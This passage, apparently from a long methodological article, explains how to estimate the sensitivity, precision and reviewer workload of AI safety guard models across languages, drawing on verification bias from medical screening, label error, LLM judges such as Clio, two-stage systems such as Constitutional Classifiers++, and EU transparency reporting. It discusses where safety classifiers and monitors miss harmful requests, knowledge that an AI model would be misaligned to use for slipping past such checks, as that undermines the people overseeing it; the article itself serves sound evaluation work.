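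| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all labelled | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Passed and labelled | 1 | 941 | 942 |
| Passed and not labelled | 99 (unseen) | 93,109 (unseen) | 93,208 |

An operator who counts only labelled requests sees 901 harmful ones, 900 of them flagged, and calculates a sensitivity of 99.9 percent, which is too high. The calculated specificity is only 16 percent, since the guard passed 941 of the 5,891 requests labelled harmless. This figure is too low because reviewers labelled every false alarm but few of the requests that the guard rightly let through.

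The operator could instead count every unread request as harmless. That brings specificity back to 95 percent but leaves sensitivity at 99.9 percent. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, analyse the same mistake in cancer screening, where researchers assume that people with a negative test and no later diagnosis are healthy. In their model, sensitivity is inflated equally however rare the disease is.

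Precision and negative predictive value are correct in this example because precision depends only on flagged requests, negative predictive value depends only on passed ones, and the reviewers labelled a fair sample of each. De Groot and colleagues warn that these measures also become biased if people use other information to choose what to check.

The distortion can be just as large in real studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) cites a study of a heart scan for coronary artery disease in which the scan had an apparent sensitivity of 98 percent and specificity of 13 percent. After correction, sensitivity was 65 percent and specificity was 67 percent.

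### The correction and its assumption

Begg and Greenes use the labelled requests to estimate how many harmful requests are among the unlabelled ones. Let F be the number of flagged requests and U the number of passed requests. Let p be the harmful share of the labelled flagged requests and q the harmful share of the labelled passed requests. Then:

sensitivity = F × p / (F × p + U × q)

In the example, F × p is 900 and U × q is 94,150 × 1/942, or about 100, so the corrected sensitivity is 90 percent. Each labelled passed request represents about 100 such requests, so the single miss in the sample counts as about 100 misses.

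The correction assumes that labels are "missing at random", meaning that whether a request was labeled depended only on the guard's verdict and any other recorded facts the operator includes in the weighting, such as language. Among passed requests in the same language, a harmful one must be no more likely to get a label than a harmless one. This assumption fails if reviewers look at passed requests because the wording seemed odd or the account was already under suspicion.

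Alonzo applies the correction to 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart under strain. Doctors checked for coronary artery disease in 62.5 percent of the patients with a positive scan but only 6.9 percent of those with a negative one. The correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 74.1 percent to 24.0 percent.

The corrected figure relies on 28 checked patients with a negative scan, 15 of whom had the disease. The formula assumes that the same share, 54 percent, of all 407 patients with a negative scan had it. If doctors mostly checked the patients who seemed most ill, that share is too high and the corrected sensitivity is too low. A method by Kosinski and Barnhart, which Alonzo also describes, avoids this assumption by calculating sensitivity for every possible number of patients with the disease among those not checked.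 The results range from about 10 to 83 percent.

De Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can test the assumption from the data, because it concerns information that nobody recorded. A guard's operator can avoid the problem by choosing at random which passed requests to check, because random selection makes the assumption true by design.

### How many passed requests to label

Weighting removes the bias, but the result still depends on a few misses. If the operator in the example drew many samples of 942, the results would vary as follows.

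| Misses in the sample | How often | Estimated misses in all | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 100 | 90% |
| 2 | 18% | 200 | 82% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 300 or more | 75% or less |

More than a third of such audits would find no misses, but the guard could still have missed harmful requests. By the rule of three, if a random sample of n items contains no cases, the 95 percent upper limit for the true rate is about 3/n. For this sample, the limit is 3/942, or 0.32 percent of the passed requests, which is consistent with as many as about 300 misses and a sensitivity as low as 75 percent. If the sample contains one miss, the 95 percent interval for sensitivity runs from about 62 to 99.7 percent.

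Ten misses would narrow the interval to about 83 to 95 percent. The next table shows how many passed requests reviewers would have to label to find ten misses on average, for the same guard at three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Misses per 100,000 requests | Labels needed to expect ten misses | Chance that 942 labels include no miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 1,815 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 9,415 | 37% |
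| 0.1% | 10 | 94,915 | 91% |

Halving the prevalence of harmful content roughly doubles the number of labels reviewers need to expect ten misses. The number also grows as the guard improves, because there are fewer misses to find. At a sensitivity of 99 percent, reviewers would need about ten times as many labels as at 90 percent.

Auditing the same share of traffic in every language therefore gives the worst measurements for the smallest language communities. Suppose 1 percent of requests are harmful in two languages, one with a million requests a month and the other with 10,000. Labelling 1 percent of the requests that the guard model passes gives 9,415 labels and about ten misses in the large language. In the small one, it gives 94 labels, usually with no misses among them. When there are none, the rule of three gives a lower bound on sensitivity of only 23 percent.

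The operator needs a similar number of labels in each language to measure both equally well. In the small language, that means reading every request the guard passed that month. Spreading the work over ten months would reduce the monthly load, but the guard and its users may change in that time.

### Why several guards' flags are not enough

In the Polish field test, Wróbel and colleagues had the resources to label only prompts that at least one guard had flagged, so they report precision but not sensitivity. They acknowledge this limitation and cite the results of their own Bielik Guard on fully labelled test sets as indirect evidence that it catches enough harmful content. But those sets contain far more harmful text than ordinary traffic, and a different mix of it.

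The field test does set an upper limit on sensitivity. The older version of the smaller Bielik Guard found 74 harmful prompts and the newer version found 66, using the same five categories, so the newer version's sensitivity is at most 89 percent. It could be much lower, because nobody labelled the prompts that no model flagged. Qwen3Guard alone flagged 581 of the 3,000 prompts, which leaves up to 2,419 unlabelled. If 1 percent of those were harmful, the limit would fall to 67 percent. Labelling a random 300 of them and finding none harmful would have ruled out more than about 24 missed harmful prompts.

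Labels for flagged requests alone can still show how two guards compare. Each guard's sensitivity is the number of harmful requests it caught divided by the total number of harmful requests. That total is unknown, but it is the same for both guards, so it cancels in the ratio of their sensitivities. *Comparing Dichotomous Screening-Tests When Individuals Negative on Both Tests Are Not Verified* (1997) applies this to medical tests and expresses the trade-off as extra false positives per extra true positive. By this measure, the older Bielik version raised about two extra false alarms for each extra harmful prompt it caught.

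Such a comparison requires a single definition of harm. Wróbel and colleagues had annotators judge every flagged prompt under each guard's list of categories. Their labels could be used to compare all seven guards on one list, but the paper does not include that comparison.

An operator who cannot run two guards on the same requests could randomly assign each user to one of them. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, explain that comparing the number of cases found in two groups of equal size gives the tests' relative sensitivity, provided the disease is equally common in both groups. That condition can fail if people drop out. In a cervical screening trial, women were more likely to withdraw if a health worker was to take their sample than if they could take it themselves, and those who withdrew may have been at higher risk. People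 who misuse a chatbot may likewise leave if a strict guard keeps blocking them.

The method cannot compare one guard's sensitivity across two languages, because the total number of harmful requests differs between them and does not cancel.

Pooling the flags of several guards reveals harmful requests that some guards missed and others caught, but not those that every guard missed. Suppose two guards each catch 900 of 1,000 harmful requests. If their misses are unrelated, both guards miss only about 10 requests. Measured against the other 990, each guard has an apparent sensitivity of 90.9 percent, close to the true 90 percent. If both guards miss the same 80 requests, the pool contains 920 and the apparent sensitivity rises to 97.8 percent.

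Ringham and colleagues cite a cancer screening trial in which both tests missed the same 81 of 335 cancers. The investigators found those 81 only because they had planned an extra follow-up period. Without it, they would have counted 254 cancers, and each test's sensitivity would have looked about a third higher.

Guards probably miss many of the same harmful requests. Most of the guards in the BabelSafe test had trouble with the same disguised queries, and several Polish and multilingual guards were trained on the same translated English data. Adding another guard with similar training would reveal few additional misses. A guard trained on local text might find more, but estimating how many remain requires checking a random sample of the requests that every guard passed.

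### When the labels are wrong

So far we have assumed that every label is correct, but annotators make mistakes. When harmful requests are rare, mislabeling even a small share of harmless requests as harmful can produce as many false cases as true ones.

In the next table, annotators label all 100,000 requests. They recognise every harmful request but wrongly label 1 percent of harmless ones as harmful, and these mistakes are unrelated to the guard's. The guard's true sensitivity is 90 percent in every row.

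| Prevalence | Truly harmful | Harmless but labelled harmful | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 950 | 76% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 13% |

These labelling mistakes barely matter on a balanced benchmark. But when only 1 percent of requests are harmful, about half the requests labelled harmful are harmless. The guard correctly passes nearly all of these harmless requests, and each one counts as a miss. An operator comparing languages could conclude that the guard fails in a language where harmful requests are just rarer.

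Mislabeling harmful requests as harmless distorts the sensitivity estimate much less than the opposite mistake. If annotators overlook 10 percent of the harmful requests the guard flagged and 10 percent of those it missed, a guard with a true sensitivity of 90 percent still appears to have a sensitivity of 90 percent.

In the audit of 942 passed requests, the same annotators would label about ten as harmful, and nine of those labels would be wrong. Rereading those ten requests more carefully would take little time and remove most of the error. The operator should also do this for flagged requests, to hold both groups to the same standard.

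Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when positive and negative results are checked by different standards. In a study of a test for elbow fractures, doctors planned X-rays for patients with a positive result and a telephone follow-up for those with a negative one, but 181 patients with a negative result had an X-ray anyway. De Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to correct the estimates and found that the test was less reliable at ruling out fractures than the original study had reported. An operator would make a similar mistake by having native speakers judge flagged requests and a language model judge the rest.

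The effect of wrong labels also depends on whether the guard makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Pavlou and colleagues explain that a faulty reference test makes the test being evaluated look worse if the two tests' errors are independent, and better if they tend to occur in the same patients. Suppose that at a prevalence of 1 percent, the guard had flagged all 990 harmless requests that annotators labelled harmful, perhaps because both reacted to the same words. The guard's apparent sensitivity would then be 95 percent, and its apparent precision would be 32 percent instead of 15.

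Machine translation can lead the guard and the annotators to make the same error. Annotators who read requests in translation may miss an insult or slang term that was lost. A guard trained on translated text may never have learned the term either, so it passes the request and the annotators wrongly label it harmless. Wróbel and colleagues doubt that translated training data fully reflects the idioms of real Polish users.

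Annotators may also disagree because a request is borderline, and its label then depends on how the researchers count votes. In Bielik Guard's own labelled data, an average of seven to eight volunteers rated each text. A text belongs to a category if at least 60 percent of them chose it, so with eight raters it needs five votes. Wróbel and colleagues treat such disagreement as useful information and trained the guard on the percentages instead of yes-or-no labels. But measuring sensitivity requires a cut-off, and calculating sensitivity at two cut-offs would show how much the result depends on borderline texts.

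Labels that come from a detector are riskier still. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) studied software that tried to detect official economic announcements from sudden moves in share-index futures, and they could check each detection against the official calendar. On days when the US central bank was scheduled to make a statement, all 126 detections were real. In a set of days where only 10.5 percent had an inflation announcement, 487 of 596 detections were false.

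Huang and colleagues stress that nobody can identify the false items in such a dataset using only the dataset itself. Their evidence is about financial data, but the same arithmetic applies to guards. If a developer builds a set of "harmful requests" from those a guard flags in a language where harmful requests are rare, most of the set may be harmless.

### A language model as the judge

A language model can label far more requests than people can. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, Anthropic's check of its own safety classifiers. The system, also called Clio, groups conversations with the chatbot Claude by topic, so that staff can study how people use Claude without reading individual chats. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

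Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning each one was, and treated the ratings as ground truth. The model rated every conversation in the sample, whether or not a classifier had flagged it, so comparing the flags with the ratings avoids verification bias.

The average rating in each topic group had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. Where the two disagreed, the classifiers often flagged harmless conversations about job applications, network security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which matters for a multilingual service. They also flagged only 31 percent of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

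None of these figures measures sensitivity. The correlation compares averages across topics, and some of the role-play conversations may have been harmless. If the model and the classifiers missed the same kind of harm, they would agree, and comparing them would not reveal it. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio cannot identify rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

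Newer models are better judges, but an operator still has to test the judge in each language. Clio sorted synthetic conversations into the right topics with 94 percent accuracy, and its accuracy was similar across languages, but recognising a topic is easier than deciding whether a request in local slang is harmful. People therefore need to check a random sample of all the judge's verdicts, including requests it called harmless. Checking only the requests it called harmful would introduce verification bias again.

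### Finding the misses

The most reliable remedy is to have people label a random sample of passed requests in each language, sized by the number of misses the operator expects rather than by the language's share of traffic. The main objection is privacy. In the worked example, reviewers would read 941 harmless requests, some of them personal, to find one harmful one. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio partly to avoid having people read private requests, and also mention the strain that distressing material puts on reviewers.

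Operators can get by with fewer labels if they sample more heavily where misses are likely. If the guard gives each request a score, they can label a larger share of the requests that scored just below the threshold. They then weight each label by one divided by the request's chance of selection, a method called inverse-probability weighting.

Suppose that 90 of the 100 misses are among the 5,000 passed requests with the highest scores, and reviewers label 471 of those and 471 of the other 89,150. They can expect to find eight or nine misses, compared with one in a random sample of the same total size. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 100 to about 52, roughly the same as for a random sample nearly four times as large.

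The gain disappears if too many of the misses have low scores. If only 30 of them have high scores, the standard error rises to about 116, which is worse than with a simple random sample of the same size. This is most likely in languages that the guard handles poorly, because it may give a harmful slang phrase the same low score as a recipe. An operator should therefore start with a simple random sample in each language and switch to score-based sampling only if the misses turn out to have high scores. Even then, every passed request needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for requests that could never be selected.

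A model's predictions can also improve the estimate. Alonzo recommends "doubly robust" methods, which combine the weights with a prediction of whether each unlabelled case is positive. With a large enough sample, the result is right if either the selection probabilities or the predictions are right. The operator knows the selection probabilities in a planned audit, so poor predictions would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.

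User reports are cheaper than audits, but users choose what to report based on its content. Someone who asked for help with fraud and got it will not report it. Suppose users report 25 passed requests, 5 of them harmful. If these were treated as a random sample, the estimate would be that 20 percent of all passed requests were harmful, or 18,830 instead of 100, and that the guard's sensitivity was below 5 percent. The reports prove that the guard missed at least five harmful requests, and they can reveal new slang or tactics. But a language may have fewer reports only because its users cannot read the reporting form.

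### What a medical reporting standard would require

Medical journals have a checklist for studies of this kind, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD). The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), has 30 items. The next table applies some of them to guard evaluations in general and to the Polish field test.

| STARD requirement | In a guard evaluation | In the Polish field test |
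|---|---|---|
| How, where and when researchers found participants | Source, dates and sampling method for the requests in each language | Random, unfiltered prompts; no dates or named service |
| Cut-off for the test | The guard's threshold, and whether developers chose it before seeing the results | Default thresholds |
| Reference standard and its cut-off | Definition of harm, number of annotators and rule for settling disagreements | Two annotators, with a third for disagreements; each guard's own categories |
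| Whether assessors knew the test result | Whether annotators knew the guard's verdict | Not stated, but at least one guard had flagged every prompt they read |
| Treatment of missing and unclear results | Unlabelled requests, tied votes and middle verdicts such as "controversial" | No labels for unflagged prompts, as the paper acknowledges |
| Intended sample size and the reason for it | Number of harmful and harmless requests needed in each language | 3,000 prompts; no reason given |
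| Table of test results against true status | The four counts of right and wrong verdicts | Rates only |
| Estimates with confidence intervals | Intervals for each language | No intervals |

The item on what assessors knew matters because people search harder for signs of disease when they know a test was positive, as Pavlou and colleagues explain. An operator can prevent the same bias when people review requests by mixing flagged and passed requests in one queue and hiding the guard's verdicts.

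STARD also recommends a diagram showing how many participants reached each stage of the study. For a guard, the diagram would show how many requests the guard flagged, how many it passed, and how many of each group the reviewers labelled, so readers could see whether verification bias was likely.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items for studies of medical AI. One item covers who labelled the data and their experience. Another covers whether the target condition is distributed in the data as it would be among the intended users. To follow the second item, a developer who tested a guard on PolyGuardPrompts would have to say whether 44 percent of prompts are likely to be harmful in any of its 17 languages.

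Researchers can follow these reporting rules and still run a weak study. They also follow them inconsistently. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evidence that, after the first version of STARD appeared in 2003, study reports included only 1.4 more of its items on average. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, for a study that used sound recordings, the rows for sample size and for error and fairness analysis are blank. The checklist covers fairness assessments only "if undertaken", so a guard developer could comply without reporting results for any language separately.

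## How much work reviewers get in each language

An operator who has people review flagged requests needs reviewers who can read each language. The number of reviewers depends on how many requests the guard flags per day, and the number of flags can stay high even in a language with almost no harmful requests.

### From traffic to reviewer hours

If N requests arrive in a day, the number of flags, or alerts, is N times the alert rate:

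alerts per day = N × (π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp))

The number of alerts reviewers read for each harmful request they find is, on average, 1 divided by the guard's precision. The next table applies this to the guard from the earlier examples, which has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, in three languages with 100,000 requests a day each. The hours are based on a reviewer reading 100 alerts an hour.

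| Prevalence | Alerts a day | Harmful alerts | Reviews per find | Reviewer hours a day | Time per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,250 | 4,500 | 2.1 | 92.5 | 1.2 minutes |
| 1% | 5,850 | 900 | 6.5 | 58.5 | 3.9 minutes |
| 0.1% | 5,085 | 90 | 56.5 | 50.9 | 34 minutes |

The bottom row has 98 percent fewer harmful requests than the top row, but reviewers get only 45 percent less work, because both rows have about the same number of false alarms.

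An operator who planned from a benchmark could badly underestimate the work. At the 92.3 percent precision in the first worked example, finding 90 harmful requests would take about 98 reviews, or about an hour. In the language with a prevalence of 0.1 percent, finding the same number takes 51 hours, which is more than six eight-hour shifts.

Dividing reviewers between languages by the amount of harm found would also be a mistake. The language with the lowest prevalence has 1.6 percent of the harmful alerts in the table but 25 percent of all alerts, so its reviewers would immediately fall behind.

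The reading speed of 100 an hour comes from Tonneau and colleagues, who cite a report that platform moderators process 600 to 800 items a day. They chose the upper end because tweets are short. A chatbot request can take longer to review if it includes a long document or depends on earlier messages. At two minutes per alert, the language with the lowest prevalence would need about 170 reviewer hours a day, or 21 people.

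### A staffing simulation for Twitter

An operator with too few reviewers to read everything can have them read the most suspicious items first. Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a queue for hate speech, using the same day of tweets that gave the prevalence figures for eight languages.

They ranked the tweets in each language by a classifier's hate score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the tweet's early engagement. Engagement here means the likes, replies, retweets and quotes a tweet received within ten minutes of posting. Reviewers then read from the top of the list for as long as their time lasted:

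tweets read per day = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day / reviews per tweet

If a moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and each tweet gets three independent reviews, each moderator accounts for about 267 tweets a day. The moderator counts came from a 2023 report by X (formerly Twitter). Tonneau and colleagues assigned 31 percent of these moderators to hate speech, matching its share of X's manual moderation decisions in 2024.

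The main outcome was exposure prevented, meaning the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that went to the tweets reviewers read. At the reported staffing, reviewers prevented an average of 24.5 percent of exposure across the six languages with staff figures. They prevented a meaningful share in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. The percentage of hateful tweets they read was lower than the percentage of exposure they prevented, ranging from about 25 percent in German to 1 percent in Spanish.

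About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent a large share of exposure to hateful tweets in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. Arabic had more than nine times as many tweets, and the classifier ranked hateful tweets less well in Arabic, with an average precision of 0.08 compared with 0.12 in German. Prevalence does not explain the gap, because 0.25 percent of tweets were hateful in both languages, so a platform that staffed by prevalence would have given them equal teams.

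The next table gives the estimated cost of reaching 80 percent on each of two goals. The hourly wage, based on local prices, ranged from 20 dollars for English to 4.53 dollars for Arabic. Twitter's revenue in 2021 was 5.08 billion dollars.

| Goal | Reviews per tweet | Moderators, all eight languages | Cost, all eight (share of revenue) | Cost, English (share of revenue) | Cost, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
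| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% | 1.3% | $20.7 million |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% | 0.4% | $6.9 million |
| Read 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% | 8.2% | $13.6 million |
| Read 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% | 2.7% | $4.5 million |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that platforms could afford much stronger moderation, since the costs for English and German are well below the largest fines regulators could impose. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of global turnover, and Germany's law at the time allowed up to 50 million euros. The comparison is less favorable for all eight languages together, because English and German make up only about a fifth of the cost of preventing 80 percent of exposure. Most of the rest comes from languages where classifiers rank hate poorly, such as Arabic and Turkish, and few regulators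 that can impose large fines cover those languages.

Some of the assumptions make moderation look more expensive than it is. Three reviews per tweet is more than large platforms usually pay for, and Twitter probably had more moderators on the day of the tweets than a year later, after large staff cuts. Other assumptions make moderation look more effective than it is. The simulation uses the same ten-minute engagement count to rank the tweets and to measure the exposure prevented, whereas a real platform would have to predict which tweets will spread later. The simulation also assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read and remove it before more people see it.

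The goal of reading 80 percent of harmful items is the closer comparison for a chatbot. Reviewers could prevent most exposure by reading a few popular tweets, because two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no early engagement and the top 11 percent accounted for 80 percent of all engagement with hate. A chatbot request usually has no audience, so its operator cannot save work this way.

### The cost of finding the last cases

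Reviewing more tweets brings diminishing returns. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) trained hate speech classifiers on Nigerian tweets and tested them on a random sample of about 30,000, of which 0.16 percent were hateful. Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023. If reviewers read the 1 percent with the highest scores, or 9,200 tweets a day, they would find 60 percent of the hateful ones, and reading the top 10 percent, or 92,000, would raise that to 76 percent.

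At that prevalence, about 1,500 tweets a day are hateful. The first 9,200 reviews would find about 900 of them, or one for every ten reviews. The next 82,800 would find about 240 more, or one for every 345 reviews. An operator who looked only at the larger team's average, one hateful tweet for every 80 reviews, would not notice how few the extra reviewers found.

These figures are uncertain because the sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, so the increase from 60 to 76 percent represents about eight tweets. The classifiers are also several years old, and a better one would rank more of the hateful tweets in the top 1 percent. But the remaining ones would be those it distinguishes least well from ordinary tweets, and finding them would still take many reviews.

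### How rare cases affect the reviewers

The calculations so far treat a reviewer's verdict as correct. Psychologists have documented two ways that people judge differently when the thing they are looking for is rare, and these effects work in opposite directions.

People searching for a target miss it more often when it is rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first examined this in visual search. People missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of displays contained one, and 30 percent of targets when only 1 percent of displays did.

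Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's searches when targets appeared in 1 to 30 percent of displays with their searches when targets appeared in 40 to 60 percent. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of 1.80 standard deviations (95 percent interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. They missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms, much as a guard model does when an operator raises its threshold.

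The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

The prevalence a reviewer faces is the harmful share of the queue, which is the guard's precision. In the three languages of the first table, the queues are 49, 15 and 1.8 percent harmful. Reviewers in the language with the most harm therefore face a prevalence close to the laboratory's 50 percent baseline, while those in the language with the least face one close to its 1 percent condition. If they missed 7 and 30 percent of the harmful alerts respectively, as Wolfe's participants did, the guard and its reviewers together would catch 84 percent of harmful requests in the first language and 63 percent in the second, even though the guard's sensitivity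 would be 90 percent in both.

The opposite effect is prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as clear examples of it become rare. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence induced concept change*, ran seven studies in which people judged items one at a time. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject innocuous ones. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the effect and paid them to resist it.

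A small change of this kind would matter most where harm is rare. Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm 2 percent of false alarms because their idea of harm has widened. In the language with a prevalence of 5 percent, they would add 95 wrong decisions to 4,500 correct ones. In the language with a prevalence of 0.1 percent, they would add about 100 wrong decisions to 90 correct ones, so just over half of the requests they confirmed as harmful would be harmless.

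The evidence that concept change occurs in practical work is weaker. In the original demonstrations, people chose between two labels for items on a single scale. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, ask whether the effect is universal or depends on context. In March 2026, a researcher reported on FORRT, a site for open and reproducible research, that they had reproduced the first of the seven studies. FORRT was still looking for collaborators to run a replication with new data.

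Whether people become stricter or more inclusive as targets grow rare seems to depend on feedback. In classification experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people who learned after each item whether they had been right became stricter, while people without feedback became more inclusive. In more realistic tasks, removing feedback got rid of the extra strictness but didn't reliably make people more inclusive. This happened when drivers looked for road hazards and, in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, when experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells. With skin lesions, people became only slightly more inclusive.

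None of these studies appears to have tested content moderators. The professionals in the meta-analysis were radiologists and transport security officers, who search images, while a moderator reads text and applies a written policy. Moderators also seldom learn immediately whether a decision was right. If the pattern from the realistic tasks holds, moderators without feedback should show little bias in either direction, but an operator would have to test this.

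An operator could mix requests with known labels into the queue and track reviewers' misses and wrong confirmations in each language. Using these requests to correct reviewers is harder. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. The only one that worked, inserting short bursts in which targets were frequent and people got feedback, also raised false alarms. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues cite, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them report too many cancers.

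Tiredness and boredom may also contribute to misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, giving reviewers fewer false alarms to read should help more than telling them to concentrate.

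### Checking in two stages

An operator can cut false alarms by putting a second guard between the first one and the reviewers. A fast filter reads all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate guard. Medical screening and referral work the same way. *How one block of trials influences the next* gives the example of breast screening, where about 0.5 percent of images might show cancer and 5 to 10 percent might look suspicious enough for more tests. Even if the suspicious images include every cancer, only 5 to 10 percent of them show cancer, but that is 10 to 20 times the original prevalence.

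Suppose the filter and the slower guard both have a sensitivity of 95 percent, but the filter has a false positive rate of 10 percent and the slower guard has one of 2 percent. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful, the filter passes on 950 of those and 9,900 harmless ones, so 8.8 percent of the requests that reach the slower guard are harmful. The slower guard then flags about 903 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones, for a precision of 82 percent. Without the filter, its precision would be 32 percent.

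The drawback is that sensitivity falls from 95 to about 90 percent, because a harmful request has to be caught twice. The next table shows the results at three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Passed on by the filter | Harmful share of these | Final alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14,250 | 33.3% | 4,703 | 96.0% |
| 1% | 10,850 | 8.8% | 1,101 | 82.0% |
| 0.1% | 10,085 | 0.9% | 290 | 31.1% |

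The reviewers' work now falls by 94 percent from the top row to the bottom row, so it follows the amount of harm much more closely than it does with a single guard. In the language with the lowest prevalence, reviewers would read 290 alerts a day instead of 5,085 and still find the same number of harmful requests.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, so that the slower guard is no more likely to wrongly flag a harmless request that the filter also flagged than any other harmless request. That is seldom true, because guards trained on similar data tend to react to the same words. If the slower guard wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless requests that the filter passed on, instead of 2 percent, precision at a prevalence of 1 percent would fall from 82 percent to 48 percent.

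In the extreme case, the filter also flags every harmless request that the slower guard wrongly flags, and the slower guard also misses every harmful request that the filter misses. The two stages together would then have the same 95 percent sensitivity and 32 percent precision as the slower guard alone, so the filter would save computing but wouldn't reduce the reviewers' work. An operator should therefore measure the slower guard's error rates in each language on requests that the filter has passed on, rather than multiply the two stages' benchmark figures.

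*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a filter that uses a probe, a simple calculation on the chat model's internal activity that takes almost no compute. The second is a slower guard, a separate language model, and the system combines the two scores to make its final decision.

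The developers had reason to use such different components because, on a set of test exchanges, the probe's scores were less strongly correlated with a classifier's than the scores of two separately trained language-model classifiers were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers.

Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the slower guard, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. Out of 100,000 requests, about 5,500 would go to the slower guard and 50 would be flagged, so the guard cleared about 99 percent of the requests it received.

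Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with 0.38 percent for an earlier system, but two-stage checking does not explain the whole improvement. Their own version of the earlier design, with an input guard and an output guard, refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic. A single guard that read requests and responses together refused 0.038 percent, less than the final system, but used far more computation.

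Even if all 50 flags were wrong, the false positive rate would be about 0.05 percent, one hundredth of the rate for the guard in the first table. A rate this low is easier to achieve on a narrow set of weapons topics than for a guard that also covers insults, fraud and sexual content. A low false positive rate also does not guarantee high precision. If 10 in 100,000 requests were truly dangerous and the system caught nine of them, only 18 percent of its flags would be right.

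An average over all traffic could also hide a problem in a language with few requests. If a language accounted for 1 percent of requests and the system flagged 1 percent of those, 20 times the overall rate, those flags would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate.

### What European law requires by language

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish some of the figures needed to estimate reviewers' work in each language. They must report how many people moderate content in each official EU language and give "indicators of accuracy" for their automated systems, also by language. The Twitter simulation relied on X's report on its moderators.

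The Act does not define accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned that platforms could choose whichever measure and test data suited them. They rejected the share of correct verdicts in favour of precision and recall (sensitivity) because violations are rare. They also argued that a court or regulator weighing users' rights needs measures of both errors, since a false alarm interferes with a user's freedom of expression and a miss can leave discriminatory content online.

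The European Commission has since introduced standard templates for reporting accuracy, precision and recall in all 24 official languages. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in this format from the eight largest social media platforms, covering the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram (all 24 languages), LinkedIn (22) and X (seven) gave figures by language, although according to a later passage in the paper, LinkedIn reported by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of content.

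Reporting by country is a poor substitute for reporting by language. A figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, and reviewers who work in French also serve users in France and Luxembourg.

The platforms' overall figures illustrate what Wei and colleagues feared. The last column below is not in the reports. It is the share of violating items that a test set must contain for the other three figures to be consistent, calculated as:

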